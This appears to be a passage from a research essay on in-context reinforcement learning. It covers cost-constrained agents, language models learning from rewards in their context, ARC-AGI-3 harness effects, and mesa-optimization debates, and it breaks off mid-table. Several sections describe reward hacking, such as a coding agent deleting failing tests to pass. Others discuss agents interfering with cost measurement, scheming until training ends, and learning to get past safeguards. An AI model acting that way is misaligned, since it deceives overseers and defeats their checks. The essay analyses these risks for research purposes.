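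### Tasks far from the training tasks

An agent can also fail because a task differs too much from those it trained on. Rentschler and Roberts tested their agent on maps of six to seven tiles per side, larger than those it trained on. It still improved with experience, but less than on maps of familiar size, and its success was limited. Larger maps require longer routes and more exploration, which was already the agent's weakness.

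Many published tests don't go even this far. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if training goals lie on the black squares of a chessboard and test goals on the white ones, every test goal is new but is next to training goals, so the agent may reach it by combining routes it already knows. They therefore placed training goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the map and test ones mostly near the edge.

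They prove that the two distributions stop overlapping as the preference for the centre or the edge grows without limit. With any finite preference, every cell remains possible in both, so the test tasks can appear in training but rarely do. This is still a harder test than the chessboard, and their agent's returns rose with experience.

Noise distillation, which trains on an expert's actions with random errors added, matched algorithm distillation in Dark Room but did badly in harder settings. It scored only about 0.15 in Zhang and colleagues' walled grids, and Moeini and colleagues found that its training data lacked the variety needed for unfamiliar tasks. The data show the right route, but apparently not enough of what a learner does when it is wrong.

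These agents can handle a familiar kind of goal in an unusual place and, to some extent, a larger map. They are much less able to discover a method they have never used, as AdA's failures on tool tasks showed.

### Adapting under a cost limit

Some obstacles are limits that the agent ought to respect. Moeini and colleagues study agents that receive a cost as well as a reward after each step, and a budget $\delta$ for the total cost of an episode. Over $K$ episodes, the aim is

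$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[G_c(\tau_k)\big] \le \delta \ \text{ for every } k$$

where $G$ is the total reward of episode $\tau_k$ and $G_c$ its total cost. The limit applies to every episode, so the agent can't run up large costs while it explores and behave well only afterwards. But it applies to the average over many runs, so a single run may exceed it.

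Their training method, SCARED, uses reinforcement learning with a penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises during training whenever the episode with the highest cost is over budget. Suppose the budget is 5, $\lambda$ is 2, and two episodes have expected costs of 8 and 4. The penalty is 6, all from the first episode. Without the $\max$, it would be 4, because the second episode's unused budget would offset part of the first episode's excess. The network also receives the remaining budget as an input, so a user can set a different limit at test time without changing the network's weights.

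In the safe version of Dark Room, a 9×9 grid contains 25 obstacles that the agent can't see, and each step onto one adds 1 to the episode's cost. As the agent gained experience, its returns rose and its costs fell. The same happened with simulated robots that had to find hidden goals or run at speeds not used in training. When the cost limit was higher, the agent took more risks and earned higher returns, and nearly all episodes stayed within the limit.

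A version of algorithm distillation that imitated safe learners was competitive in the grid, though slower, but did much worse when it controlled a four-legged robot. There, its costs rose and its returns fell as its experience grew, and it didn't respond consistently to different budgets. Two methods that updated their weights during the test also failed to adjust to the budget. The distilled agent worked better with short contexts, and SCARED worked better with long ones, which Moeini and colleagues attribute to the limits of learning from a fixed dataset.

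In these experiments, the agent discovers a hidden obstacle only by stepping on it, so it has to use some of its budget to learn. The method therefore wouldn't suit a limit that must never be broken. Moeini and colleagues prove that their training procedure converges only to policies that are optimal within the budget, but the proof assumes exact optimization and doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in unfamiliar tasks.

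The rules, rewards and obstacles also stay the same throughout each test, so the results don't show whether the agent would stay within its limit if a safe route suddenly became dangerous. Its record would contain many safe trips along that route, and it would have to run into the danger at least once before it had any reason to change. In these worlds, the agent can lower the recorded cost only by avoiding obstacles. An agent that respects the limit here might still get round it in a world where it could interfere with the measurement.

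## Do language model agents learn from reward in context?

Most of the agents described so far were trained specifically to learn in context. A general language model can read a record of its own attempts and rewards without such training, since the record is text. The first models researchers tested this way used the record poorly, and recent ones use it much better. But recent models also write out their reasoning, which lets them plan in words, so it is hard to say whether their improvement comes from planning, from learning in the forward pass, or from both.

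### Early failures on simple bandits

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40%, and most runs allowed 100 presses. The prompt contained the rules and the results so far. The researchers varied the story around the game, whether the prompt hinted that the model should explore, the format of the past results and of the answer, and whether the model could reason in writing before it chose (chain-of-thought).

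Nearly every combination failed. Typically the model stopped pressing the best button after some early rounds and never went back to it. With the plainest prompt and 500 presses, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of runs. In other cases the model kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

An agent can easily abandon the best button by accident. Suppose it presses each button once and from then on picks the one with the highest average reward. If the best button fails on its first press (a 40% chance) and at least one of the others gives a reward (an 87% chance), the best button's average stays at 0 while another button's stays above 0. The agent then never presses the best button again, and this sequence alone occurs in about 35% of games.

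The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at exploring, allowed chain-of-thought, and replaced the list of results with a summary of how often the model had pressed each button and the button's average reward. GPT-4 then collected about as much reward as Thompson sampling, but it failed when the prompt gave the raw list instead of the summary. The summary contains the sufficient statistics for a bandit, so an outside program computed what a network distilled from UCB has to compute itself.

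Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran each prompt 10 or 20 times, which left the rewards too noisy to compare directly, so they counted how often models abandoned a button instead. They tested models from 2023, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from a different kind of bandit, in which the model classifies texts and receives a reward for its label instead of being shown the correct answer. Models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters learned from these rewards, even when the labels' names gave no clue to the answer. The process was unstable until the researchers modified it, and the models were poor at reasoning about their errors. An error also provides less information than a success, because if there are 50 possible labels, it rules out only one.

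### Prompting with nothing but a score

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) write in *Reward Is Enough* that language models in bandit studies, including EVOLvE by Nie and colleagues, often needed artificial help and still couldn't compete with standard algorithms. The team therefore tried a simpler method on richer tasks. After each response, the model receives a number labelled as a reward, and the next prompt contains the task and all earlier responses with their rewards. In the main version, the prompt alternates between asking for a response different from every earlier one and asking for the best response the model can give based on the high-scoring ones.

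One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of 100 puzzles in a single attempt. Over 50 attempts, with a record of its earlier attempts and their rewards, it found a correct answer to 90% of the puzzles. It solved 49% when it sampled 50 responses without that record, and 47% and 44% with Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model criticizes its own work in words.

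If every puzzle had the same 6% chance of success on each attempt, 50 independent attempts would solve about 95% of them. The model solved only 49%, which suggests that it kept making the same mistakes on many puzzles. A record of past answers could help the model avoid repeating them, even without rewards. Song and colleagues tested this by asking for different answers without showing any rewards, and the results were much worse. Setting all the rewards to zero also hurt performance, so the model was using the rewards. Performance also fell when they kept only the last three attempts.

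However, GPT-4.1 generated the rewards in this task itself by rating, after each step, how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24, so they added no outside information. The puzzle also has no hidden rules. This looks more like a guided search through a known problem than like finding an invisible goal in Dark Room.

ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, is a better test because the reward comes from the environment and the model has to explore rooms and objects. GPT-4.1 mini improved over repeated attempts at its 30 tasks and finished about 20% ahead of the other methods.

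Song and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that their method beats Self-Refine and Reflexion in all settings. With long written reasoning switched on, the open model Qwen3-32B solved 80% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, using their method and 83.3% using Self-Refine. On another competition, their method tied with Reflexion at 60%. With long reasoning switched off, their method was ahead on both competitions. Perhaps written reasoning already provides some of the same benefit, although the problem sets are small and one or two answers could account for the AIME difference.

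### Keeping experience in context or in weights

In these experiments the model repeats a single task. An agent that works for months in one code repository does many different tasks, and what it learns from one may help with the next. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* compares fourteen ways of using such experience: four rules for replaying past attempts in the context, two methods of updating the weights, and all eight combinations. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 109 tasks in four environments, each in five different orders. The experimenters scored it on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones.

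The table shows success rates for the best replay rule, which keeps one successful attempt per task until the space runs out. The weight updates use GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones.

| Method | Code repository | Office apps | Simulated laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
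| GRPO alone | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Replay alone | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Replay was clearly better than weight updates in three environments. GRPO, one of the two weight-update methods, scored higher only on the database, by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. That environment had 44 tasks, twice as many as the others, so weight updates might do better over longer streams. The other method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that sees extra feedback, lowered the mean to 27.1% when used alone.

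Replay helped partly by saving the agent from rediscovering how its environment works. In the office apps, it soon stopped looking up instructions that it had already used. But it also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the database, it increasingly submitted answers without running any test queries, and it submitted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. In one attempt shown in the paper, the agent with replay alone had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. It asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished without checking. The agent that also had GRPO asked for the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before finishing. Adding GRPO generally restored such checks while keeping the savings on lookups, though the paper doesn't establish that the extra checks caused the higher success.

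Past experience can also mislead an agent that moves to a new environment. In tests with one task order, records from each of the other three environments raised success in the code repository but lowered it in the office apps.

We can't infer much from the best replay rule about whether the model learns from rewards, because an outside program reads the rewards and discards the failures. The model only needs to imitate its own successes. Two other rules also kept failed attempts, and they did better in the code repository but worse on average. The lower average fits Monea and colleagues' finding that models have trouble learning from errors, but the failed attempts also took up space that successful ones could have used.

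### Making the gains permanent

Gou, Tu and colleagues (*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, 2026) measured how much of the gain from in-context experience they could move into the weights. Their agents first attempted a task several times, with the record of earlier attempts in context. On 749 software tasks, the model succeeded 5.3% of the time without this record and 76.4% with it. On six text-adventure games, its score rose from 18.5 to 45.6 with the record.

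Much of the gain on the software tasks may come from reusing a solution found during earlier exploration, because the retained record apparently includes a successful attempt at the same task.

To move the gain into the weights, Gou and colleagues ask the model what it would do at each recorded decision, given the record of the whole experience. They train the model to give the same answers without that record. This requires no further attempts in the environment. The trained model succeeded on 51.4% of the software tasks, keeping 64.8% of the gain, and it kept 93.4% of the gain on the games. Training directly on the recorded attempts kept only 3.8% of the gain on the software tasks and none on the games, probably because it also teaches the model to imitate its unsuccessful exploration.

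Ordinary reinforcement learning was far less efficient. On the software tasks it reached 17.7% while using 9.6 times as many attempts, and on the games it reached 29.9 while using 57.2 times as many. These ratios count reinforcement learning's complete training run even if its best result came earlier, so they may overstate the difference somewhat. Still, these models learned much more per attempt from reading about past attempts than from having their actions reinforced.

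### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Human testers could solve all of the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that their average score on the public games was 48%. The best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

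In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of non-public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the program that connects the model to the game and controls what the model sees of its own past. The Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

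| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had described the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show the same effect.

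Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores come from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

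Performance falls when the context loses earlier material, as in Ma and colleagues' interrupted bandit, although the weights stay the same. But the harness that lowered Sol's score mostly removed Sol's conclusions and plans rather than its record of moves. This suggests that Sol depended on written reasoning to learn the games, at least under those conditions.

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. It adapted very quickly to unfamiliar rules. But those rules are deterministic, so one observation can show what an action does, whereas a noisy bandit requires many.

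### Planning in written reasoning

Suppose a language model plays on the walled grid and bumps into the wall. It might write that east is blocked, that the wall probably extends north and south, and that the southern way round looks shorter. This is explicit planning by Bush and colleagues' definition. On the next trial, the model can read its note and go straight to the gap. Someone who saw only its moves would see its route get shorter with experience, as an in-context learner's would.

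Astra's visible notes contain plans of this kind. In one game it listed, in its own shorthand, the order in which it would lengthen and shorten parts of a mechanism. In a separate test where ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote search programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system that can plan with a working model built for each game. Its developers report that it scored 100% on the public games.

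So explicit planning contributes to some of these results. Planning alone can't explain them, because the model first has to learn the rules from experience. For example, it has to infer from its context that a certain move turns a block before it can plan a sequence of turns. That inference might happen in the text the model writes or within the forward pass.

Song and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate learning from search. They asked a model to write the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training data ended. Repeated sampling and verbal self-criticism soon stopped improving the abstracts. With rewards in its context, the model kept improving over 200 attempts, as measured by how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in its version. The new information must have come from the rewards, so the model wasn't just searching what it already knew. It could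 still have been using the rewards to guide a search, by changing a few phrases, seeing whether the reward rose, and reasoning in writing about what to try next.

The other studies only partly separate these gains from the effects of written reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied chain-of-thought directly and found that it wasn't enough without a summary, but their one successful setup used both. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* ran its model with long written reasoning switched off, and replay still raised success by more than 20 points. This is the best evidence here that such gains don't depend on lengthy planning in text, although the agent could still write code and test ideas in the environment.

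Astra's 96.7% at no reasoning effort doesn't establish the same thing, because the model could still write visible notes and the setting doesn't reveal what the network computes before each word. Song and colleagues found that 29% of the attention heads they examined in Qwen3-32B attended significantly more or less to high-reward responses, compared with 5% expected by chance. High-reward responses may also differ in wording, so these heads weren't necessarily responding to the reward. Like the sparse-autoencoder evidence from Llama, the finding makes it plausible that a forward pass uses reward information, but it doesn't measure how much of an agent's improvement depends on that.

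### Learning to exploit a flawed reward

An agent that learns from reward gets better at whatever the reward measures, which may not be what its designer wanted. McKee-Reid and colleagues (2024) found that feedback within the context can lead a language model to exploit a flawed reward. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward whenever all its tests pass. After several failed attempts to fix the code, it deletes the failing test and gets the reward. An agent that learns from its context will then tend to delete failing tests again, because that is the only action in its context that earned a reward. Since the weights haven't changed, an evaluation that allows only one attempt, or clears the context between attempts, could miss this behaviour.

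Song and colleagues' experiments show why it helps to have a second measure that the model can't see. In the Game of 24, the model's rewards came from its own imperfect ratings, while a separate program checked the arithmetic. Correct answers increased, so the model wasn't just learning to raise its own ratings. The test with unseen abstracts provides weaker evidence because its measure counts how much of the original wording appears and doesn't penalize extra words. Unless the length is fixed, a model could score higher by writing more without getting closer to the real abstract.

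Benchmark designers can also deny models the means to cheat. The models playing ARC-AGI-3 never see their score, and ARC Prize found no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox where it ran code. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, the agents could not access the reference solutions for the code and database tasks.

Weight updates could make an exploit persist even after the context is cleared. GRPO restored useful checks in that study because the graders rewarded correct work, but under a flawed grader it would reinforce the exploit instead. Gou and colleagues' method would have the same problem. If the recorded experience includes a trick that earned reward, training could move the trick into the weights along with everything else the agent had learned.

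## Is this a third way of getting round obstacles?

The in-context learner on the walled grid seemed to get round the obstacle in a third way, using neither a fixed skill nor planning. Some researchers would instead call it a fixed skill that takes the past as input. Others suspect that these networks contain a planner that nobody has found yet.

### A skill whose input is the past

A nurse who follows a printed protocol gives one antibiotic, checks the patient's fever after two days, and switches to another drug if the fever hasn't dropped. The treatment depends on how the patient responds, but the nurse doesn't weigh up treatments, because the people who wrote the protocol already did. On the skill view, an in-context learner also follows a protocol, one produced by the outer loop, since the frozen network is a fixed function from histories to actions.

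A protocol works well only for the cases its writers considered, which helps explain why in-context learners adapt well to the kinds of difficulty in their training and badly to others. AdA tried out combinations of objects without trouble but failed when it had to push one object with another, even after a demonstration. Wang and colleagues' networks, trained on linked arms, did badly on independent ones.

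As it stands, though, the argument covers too much, since a planner that runs an unchanging program is also a fixed function of its inputs. A defender can narrow the claim by calling something a skill if training settled the responses themselves, and not just a procedure for working them out. The nurse's protocol lists what to do after each result, whereas a chess program that searches ahead finds moves its programmers never considered. The narrower claim is about what a network contains, so it can be true of one network and false of another. It is plausible for Dark Room, where the critic's rule depends on little more than whether and where the record contains a reward. It is much less plausible for a noisy bandit with ten arms, which has far too many possible records for training to have settled a response to each.

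### A search inside the network

The usual vocabulary for the hidden-search view comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the optimizing. When training produces a network that runs its own search, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and the objective of its search the mesa-objective, which can differ from the objective that training rewarded.

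They also give a reason to expect such networks when tasks vary a lot. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on giving the network the ability to do $x$ bits of optimizing for itself in each task, and it divides the rest among $N$ tasks that each need a different policy. The best choice is

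$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x) = x^2$. With two tasks, the network should supply 1 bit per task itself and training about 5,000. With 100 tasks, the network should supply 50 bits per task and training 75. With 200 tasks, all of training should go toward the network's own ability, leaving the network to do all the task-specific work. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One assumption, that each task needs a completely different policy, fits in-context learners poorly, because AdA's 25 billion tasks share most of their parts.

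The model also doesn't show that the network's own contribution has to be a search. Dark Room has 81 possible goals, so identifying the right behaviour takes about 6.3 bits of information, and an agent can get all of it by moving around until it receives a reward. Varied tasks favour networks that do some of the work after the task begins, but the networks can do that work by trial and error.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a bias towards simple programs to favour search, because a program that solves any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn in one very long maze. They expect limits on computing time to discourage search, but they expect memory to help it because the network can store intermediate results. In-context learners have plenty of memory, but many of them get only one forward pass per action.

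Search does arise in practice. In *Interpreting learned search*, the first version of their Sokoban paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a transition model and a value function inside a network trained with a model-free method. A search needs something like the first to predict where moves lead and something like the second to score the results. But the Sokoban agents have nothing to learn from failed attempts. Among networks that do learn from their record of past moves, the closest cases are Ritter and colleagues' Episodic Planning Network and Fang and Rajan's maze network, which connect remembered moves to the goal before those moves are needed for a decision. Whether this background planning makes them mesa-optimizers depends on how strictly one defines "search", since Fang and Rajan's network has no alternative paths to score.

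### Should learning inside the activations surprise anyone?

People argued about much the same question in August 2020 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Adam Scholl's post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* summarized an interview with Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, about a 2018 paper. Botvinick's group had trained a recurrent network using Wang and colleagues' 2016 method, and the network seemed to contain a second reinforcement learning algorithm that ran through changes in its activity.

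According to Botvinick, the group hadn't been trying to produce this. They concluded that it would happen whenever a system has a memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains its weights, and its tasks resemble one another. They also proposed that the brain works similarly, with the dopamine system training the prefrontal cortex to learn by itself.

In one experiment, a two-armed bandit alternated between stable periods and periods when the payoffs kept changing. People learn faster in the volatile periods, and so did the network, even though its weights were fixed. Its learning rate ended up very different from that of the algorithm that had trained it. Scholl saw this as a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization, and as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it.

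Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory". If an agent can't see which arm is best, the best policy has to depend on what earlier pulls paid, and a training method that works will find a policy close to the best. He was happy to say that the network had learned a learning algorithm and that the learning took place in its activity. His complaint was that readers treated a predictable result as important evidence. Hubinger agreed that the result was neither new nor informative about the network's internal structure. (His own 2019 paper had named Wang and colleagues' and Duan and colleagues' work as the closest that machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimizers, but coming close is compatible with not having shown it.)

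Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, pointed out that a simple rule could solve one of the tasks discussed. The rule picks the image that earned the most in the last ten steps 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random. The writer Gwern answered that researchers in this area believe the networks do better than that, by tracking the sufficient statistics of the Bayes-optimal solution. Mikulik and colleagues' comparisons, published the same year, support Gwern, but only on behaviour in bandit tasks. Wichers's main point still holds, because a network that counts successes and failures and applies a simple decision rule to them isn't searching either.

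Scholl found it hard to imagine how Duan and colleagues' maze agent could find its target so reliably without something like search. He also pointed to Wang and colleagues' evidence of look-ahead planning in the two-step task, though four stored responses could produce the same behaviour. Shah replied that if "search" means a certain kind of algorithm, good behaviour can't show that a network contains it, and that if the word covers any fast learning, every generally intelligent policy is a mesa-optimizer by definition and no experiment can count for or against the idea.

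Shah seems right about what the result could show, but he is less convincing about how predictable it was. Training often fails to find a near-optimal policy (he did mention that this step had many caveats). For example, it failed on Duan and colleagues' largest bandit, and with an ordinary recurrent network in AdA's world. It takes experiments to find out when training reaches the best policy that theory describes.

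### Trying routes in the world

Nobody in that thread explicitly argued that this kind of learning is a separate category, but two other essays contain most of the argument for it. Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) in response to Hubinger and colleagues. He uses "selection" to mean generating candidates, getting feedback on each and keeping the best, so that only the final choice matters. He uses "control" to mean taking a single path through the world, where every step counts. A heat-seeking missile is a controller. An agent playing a bandit is also a controller, because each pull is a real win or loss and also gives the agent information.

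Demski objects that a definition based on internal search leaves out some powerful controllers. A missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by a formula. It would represent an objective and work out how to reach it, but it would have no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense because it wouldn't search. Fang and Rajan's network does something similar in the open grid, where it computes a direction from two positions.

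An in-context learner partly resembles a selection process and partly a controller. When a trial ends and the world resets, every route is available again, so the agent can try one after another, as a selection process would. But it also bears the consequences of each attempt, as a controller does. Demski ends up unsure whether his distinction is between kinds of system or only between ways of analysing them.

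The distinction in John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) fits better. The planner on the walled grid tries out routes on its map, while the in-context learner tries them in the territory, by walking. In an example from *Control vs Selection*, someone who builds a house by selection considers a few blueprints and builds only one. A learner without a model would have to build the houses to find out which ones stand up.

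That can take many failed attempts, and each one may damage the agent. Suppose an agent faces ten closed doors and only one leads out. If it tries them one at a time without repeating any, it fails 4.5 times on average. If each failure has a 10% chance of wrecking the agent, it gets out only 65% of the time.

A planner that can't tell which door is right also has to try them, but it can use everything it has already learned. Suppose it has learned, while looking for something else, that five of the doors open onto the same dead-end corridor. It rules out all five without trying them and fails only twice on average. A learner that merely avoids doors it has already tried can't use this information and still fails 4.5 times on average. Meta-training can narrow the gap by storing useful inferences in the weights, as it did when Fang and Rajan's network learned that moves in the maze are reversible.

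Wentworth suggests that maps matter because they generalize, which helps a system that doesn't find out until later which game it is playing. A map helped Ritter and colleagues' agent, whose goal kept changing. In Dark Room the goal stays put and a failed episode only wastes time, so a network has little need for one. Many tasks probably fall between these extremes. A comment on *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* points out that most optimization goes back and forth between the model and the world, and that the resources each sample takes are a key factor.

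Trial and error is hardest to distinguish from planning in the simplest tasks. UCB gives each arm a score and picks the highest, which counts as a search over ten outputs on a generous reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition. One commenter under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* was willing to count a bandit algorithm's updates as a benign kind of search, but added that this wasn't how they normally used the word. In a bandit, an action has no consequences beyond its payoff, so estimating the payoff is nearly the same as predicting the future. This is no longer true once an agent has to combine several actions.

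### Two questions instead of one

Much of this disagreement goes away if one asks two questions about an agent. The first is whether its behaviour uses new experience, meaning the results of its actions since the task began, beyond what it can see now. The second is whether it compares possible futures when it acts. An agent can do either without the other.

| | Doesn't compare futures when it acts | Compares futures when it acts |
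|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use new experience | The fixed skill on the walled grid | AlphaZero; Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent |
| Uses new experience | UCB and Q-learning; probably the networks distilled from them and the Dark Room networks; Fang and Rajan's open-grid network | The planner on the walled grid; Son and colleagues' agent with added planning; I-TAP; language models that write out plans |

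The Sokoban agent belongs in the top row even though it has a memory, because that memory holds a plan for a board the agent can see. Ritter and colleagues' network and Fang and Rajan's maze network belong in the bottom row, but they are hard to place in a column because they plan before the decision. AdA and the Llama model that played for points also use new experience, but it's unclear from the evidence whether they compare futures.

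The lower left cell isn't empty. Q-learning belongs there, because its update rule uses rewards without predicting where an action would lead. Wu and colleagues' distilled networks probably belong there too, since they imitate Q-learning closely.

Trial and error is a third way of getting round obstacles, different from a fixed skill and from planning. In-context reinforcement learning is not the same as trial and error, because the definition only requires that the agent use new experience, and some agents that fit it also plan. The skill view is about when the optimization took place, and most of it may have happened during training for agents in any of the four cells.

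### A target that arrives with the rewards

An experimenter can change where an in-context learner goes by changing its context rather than its weights. For example, a Dark Room network should head for whichever corner held the rewards in the episodes in its context. Similarly, one demonstration made AdA turn right at a fork where it usually turned left.

A goal realist can say that this is what a goal representation looks like. A separate piece of information determines where the behaviour leads, and replacing it leaves the agent's skills unchanged. In this respect the context resembles the "goal slot" that Belrose and Pope argue against. A reductionist can answer that the record is an input like any other. A satnav will guide a driver to any address, and even searches for the route, but nobody concludes that it wants to get there.

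The realist also has to explain why the record represents a goal rather than a belief. Someone who hears that the bakery has moved will walk to a different street, but they still want bread. In the same way, the rewards in the context may only give the network information about where reward is. If the network has a goal at all, a better candidate is its general tendency to go where the record shows a reward. That tendency is in the weights, so clearing the context doesn't remove it.

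Even this tendency needn't come from a desire for reward. If a distilled network were trained in the same way to imitate agents that avoided the cells marked with a 1, it would avoid them too.

In-context learning also complicates attempts to measure goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a decision is goal-directed towards an objective to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimizes that objective. A Dark Room network wanders in its first episode and may walk straight to the hidden cell in its tenth. Its measured goal-directedness towards reaching that cell would then rise from almost nothing to nearly the maximum, even though its weights stayed the same. Another method estimates an agent's capabilities and then measures how fully it uses them, but an in-context learner's capabilities keep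 changing during the test.

The same paper raises the problem of how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The Dark Room network's behaviour fits "reach this cell", "reach whichever cell gave a reward last" and "do what a trained agent would do here" equally well. Moving the reward midway would rule out some of these descriptions, but there would always be finer descriptions left to tell apart.

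### What a detour shows

If brittle heuristics and explicit reasoning were the only possible explanations, as in Carlsmith's contrast, a detour would be strong evidence of planning. Suppose a fixed skill and a planner are equally likely at the outset, and a planner gets round the wall by the fifth trial 90% of the time and a fixed skill 5% of the time. Seeing the detour raises the probability of a planner from 50% to 95%. Now suppose there is a third equally likely possibility, a trial-and-error learner that also succeeds 90% of the time. The same detour then raises the probability of a planner only from 33% to 49%.

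What else we can infer from a detour depends on the kind of agent that made it. If the agent is following a learned protocol, its training probably rewarded getting past obstacles of this sort, so we can expect more detours round similar ones. The detour is poor evidence of how the agent will handle unfamiliar obstacles. It is also better evidence of what training rewarded than of any objective inside the agent, just as a bottle cap's shape reflects its designer's purpose.

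If the agent searches, the detour is evidence that it ranks plans by an objective, and it could pursue that objective round obstacles that its training never included. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this case. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may navigate competently to the red objects. But they acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective, so even an agent that searches may not have one.

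A trial-and-error learner might also start with the red objects. When they brought no reward, it would try other things and, after some wasted trips, could end up at the blue doors. This works only if someone keeps supplying rewards that measure the right thing. The learner's detours show that recorded rewards influence its behavior, but not that it foresees anything. It would have trouble with an obstacle that gives it only one chance, such as an overseer who shuts it down after the first attempt, unless its training or a record of another agent's attempts already covered the case.

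This limit matters for scheming. An agent that behaves well only until training is over has to expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues think an agent could hardly discover this through exploration, so it would have to infer it or start out with some expectation of it. *Selection vs Control* argues that a powerful controller that doesn't search internally might be severely misaligned but wouldn't carry out an explicitly planned betrayal. Demski adds that nobody understands such systems well enough to be confident of this. The reassurance also doesn't cover agents that both learn from reward and plan. A language model agent can learn by trial and error how one safeguard works and then reason in writing about how to get past the next.

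## Which experiments would tell the three sources apart?

Whether an agent gets past a wall reveals little about how it did so. The number of steps it takes on each trial reveals more, but not enough to tell the three sources apart. On the grid, the wall lengthens the shortest route from four steps to eight. If a trial ends at the goal or after 100 steps, and a bump counts as a step, we can predict exactly how many steps simple versions of the three kinds of agent would take on each trial.

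### Step counts at the wall

The fixed skill comes in two versions. The first was trained only on the open grid and always walks east. The second was trained on thousands of visible walls and takes the shortest route around any wall it sees. When it sees no wall, it also walks east.

The trial-and-error learner remembers where the goal is and responds only to the record of its moves. In each cell it tries east first, and if east has already failed there, it moves north or south at random. In the goal's column it turns towards the goal. After a success, it repeats the last move it made in each cell.

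As before, the planner searches its map and corrects the map after each bump. It picks at random between untried routes of equal length, and chooses an untried route over a tried one only if the untried route is shorter.

| Agent | Visible wall: trials 1, 2 and 5 | Hidden wall: trials 1, 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill from the open grid | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Skill from many visible walls | 8, 8, 8 | 100, 100, 100 |
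| Trial-and-error learner | 21.2, 8, 8 | 21.2, 8, 8 |
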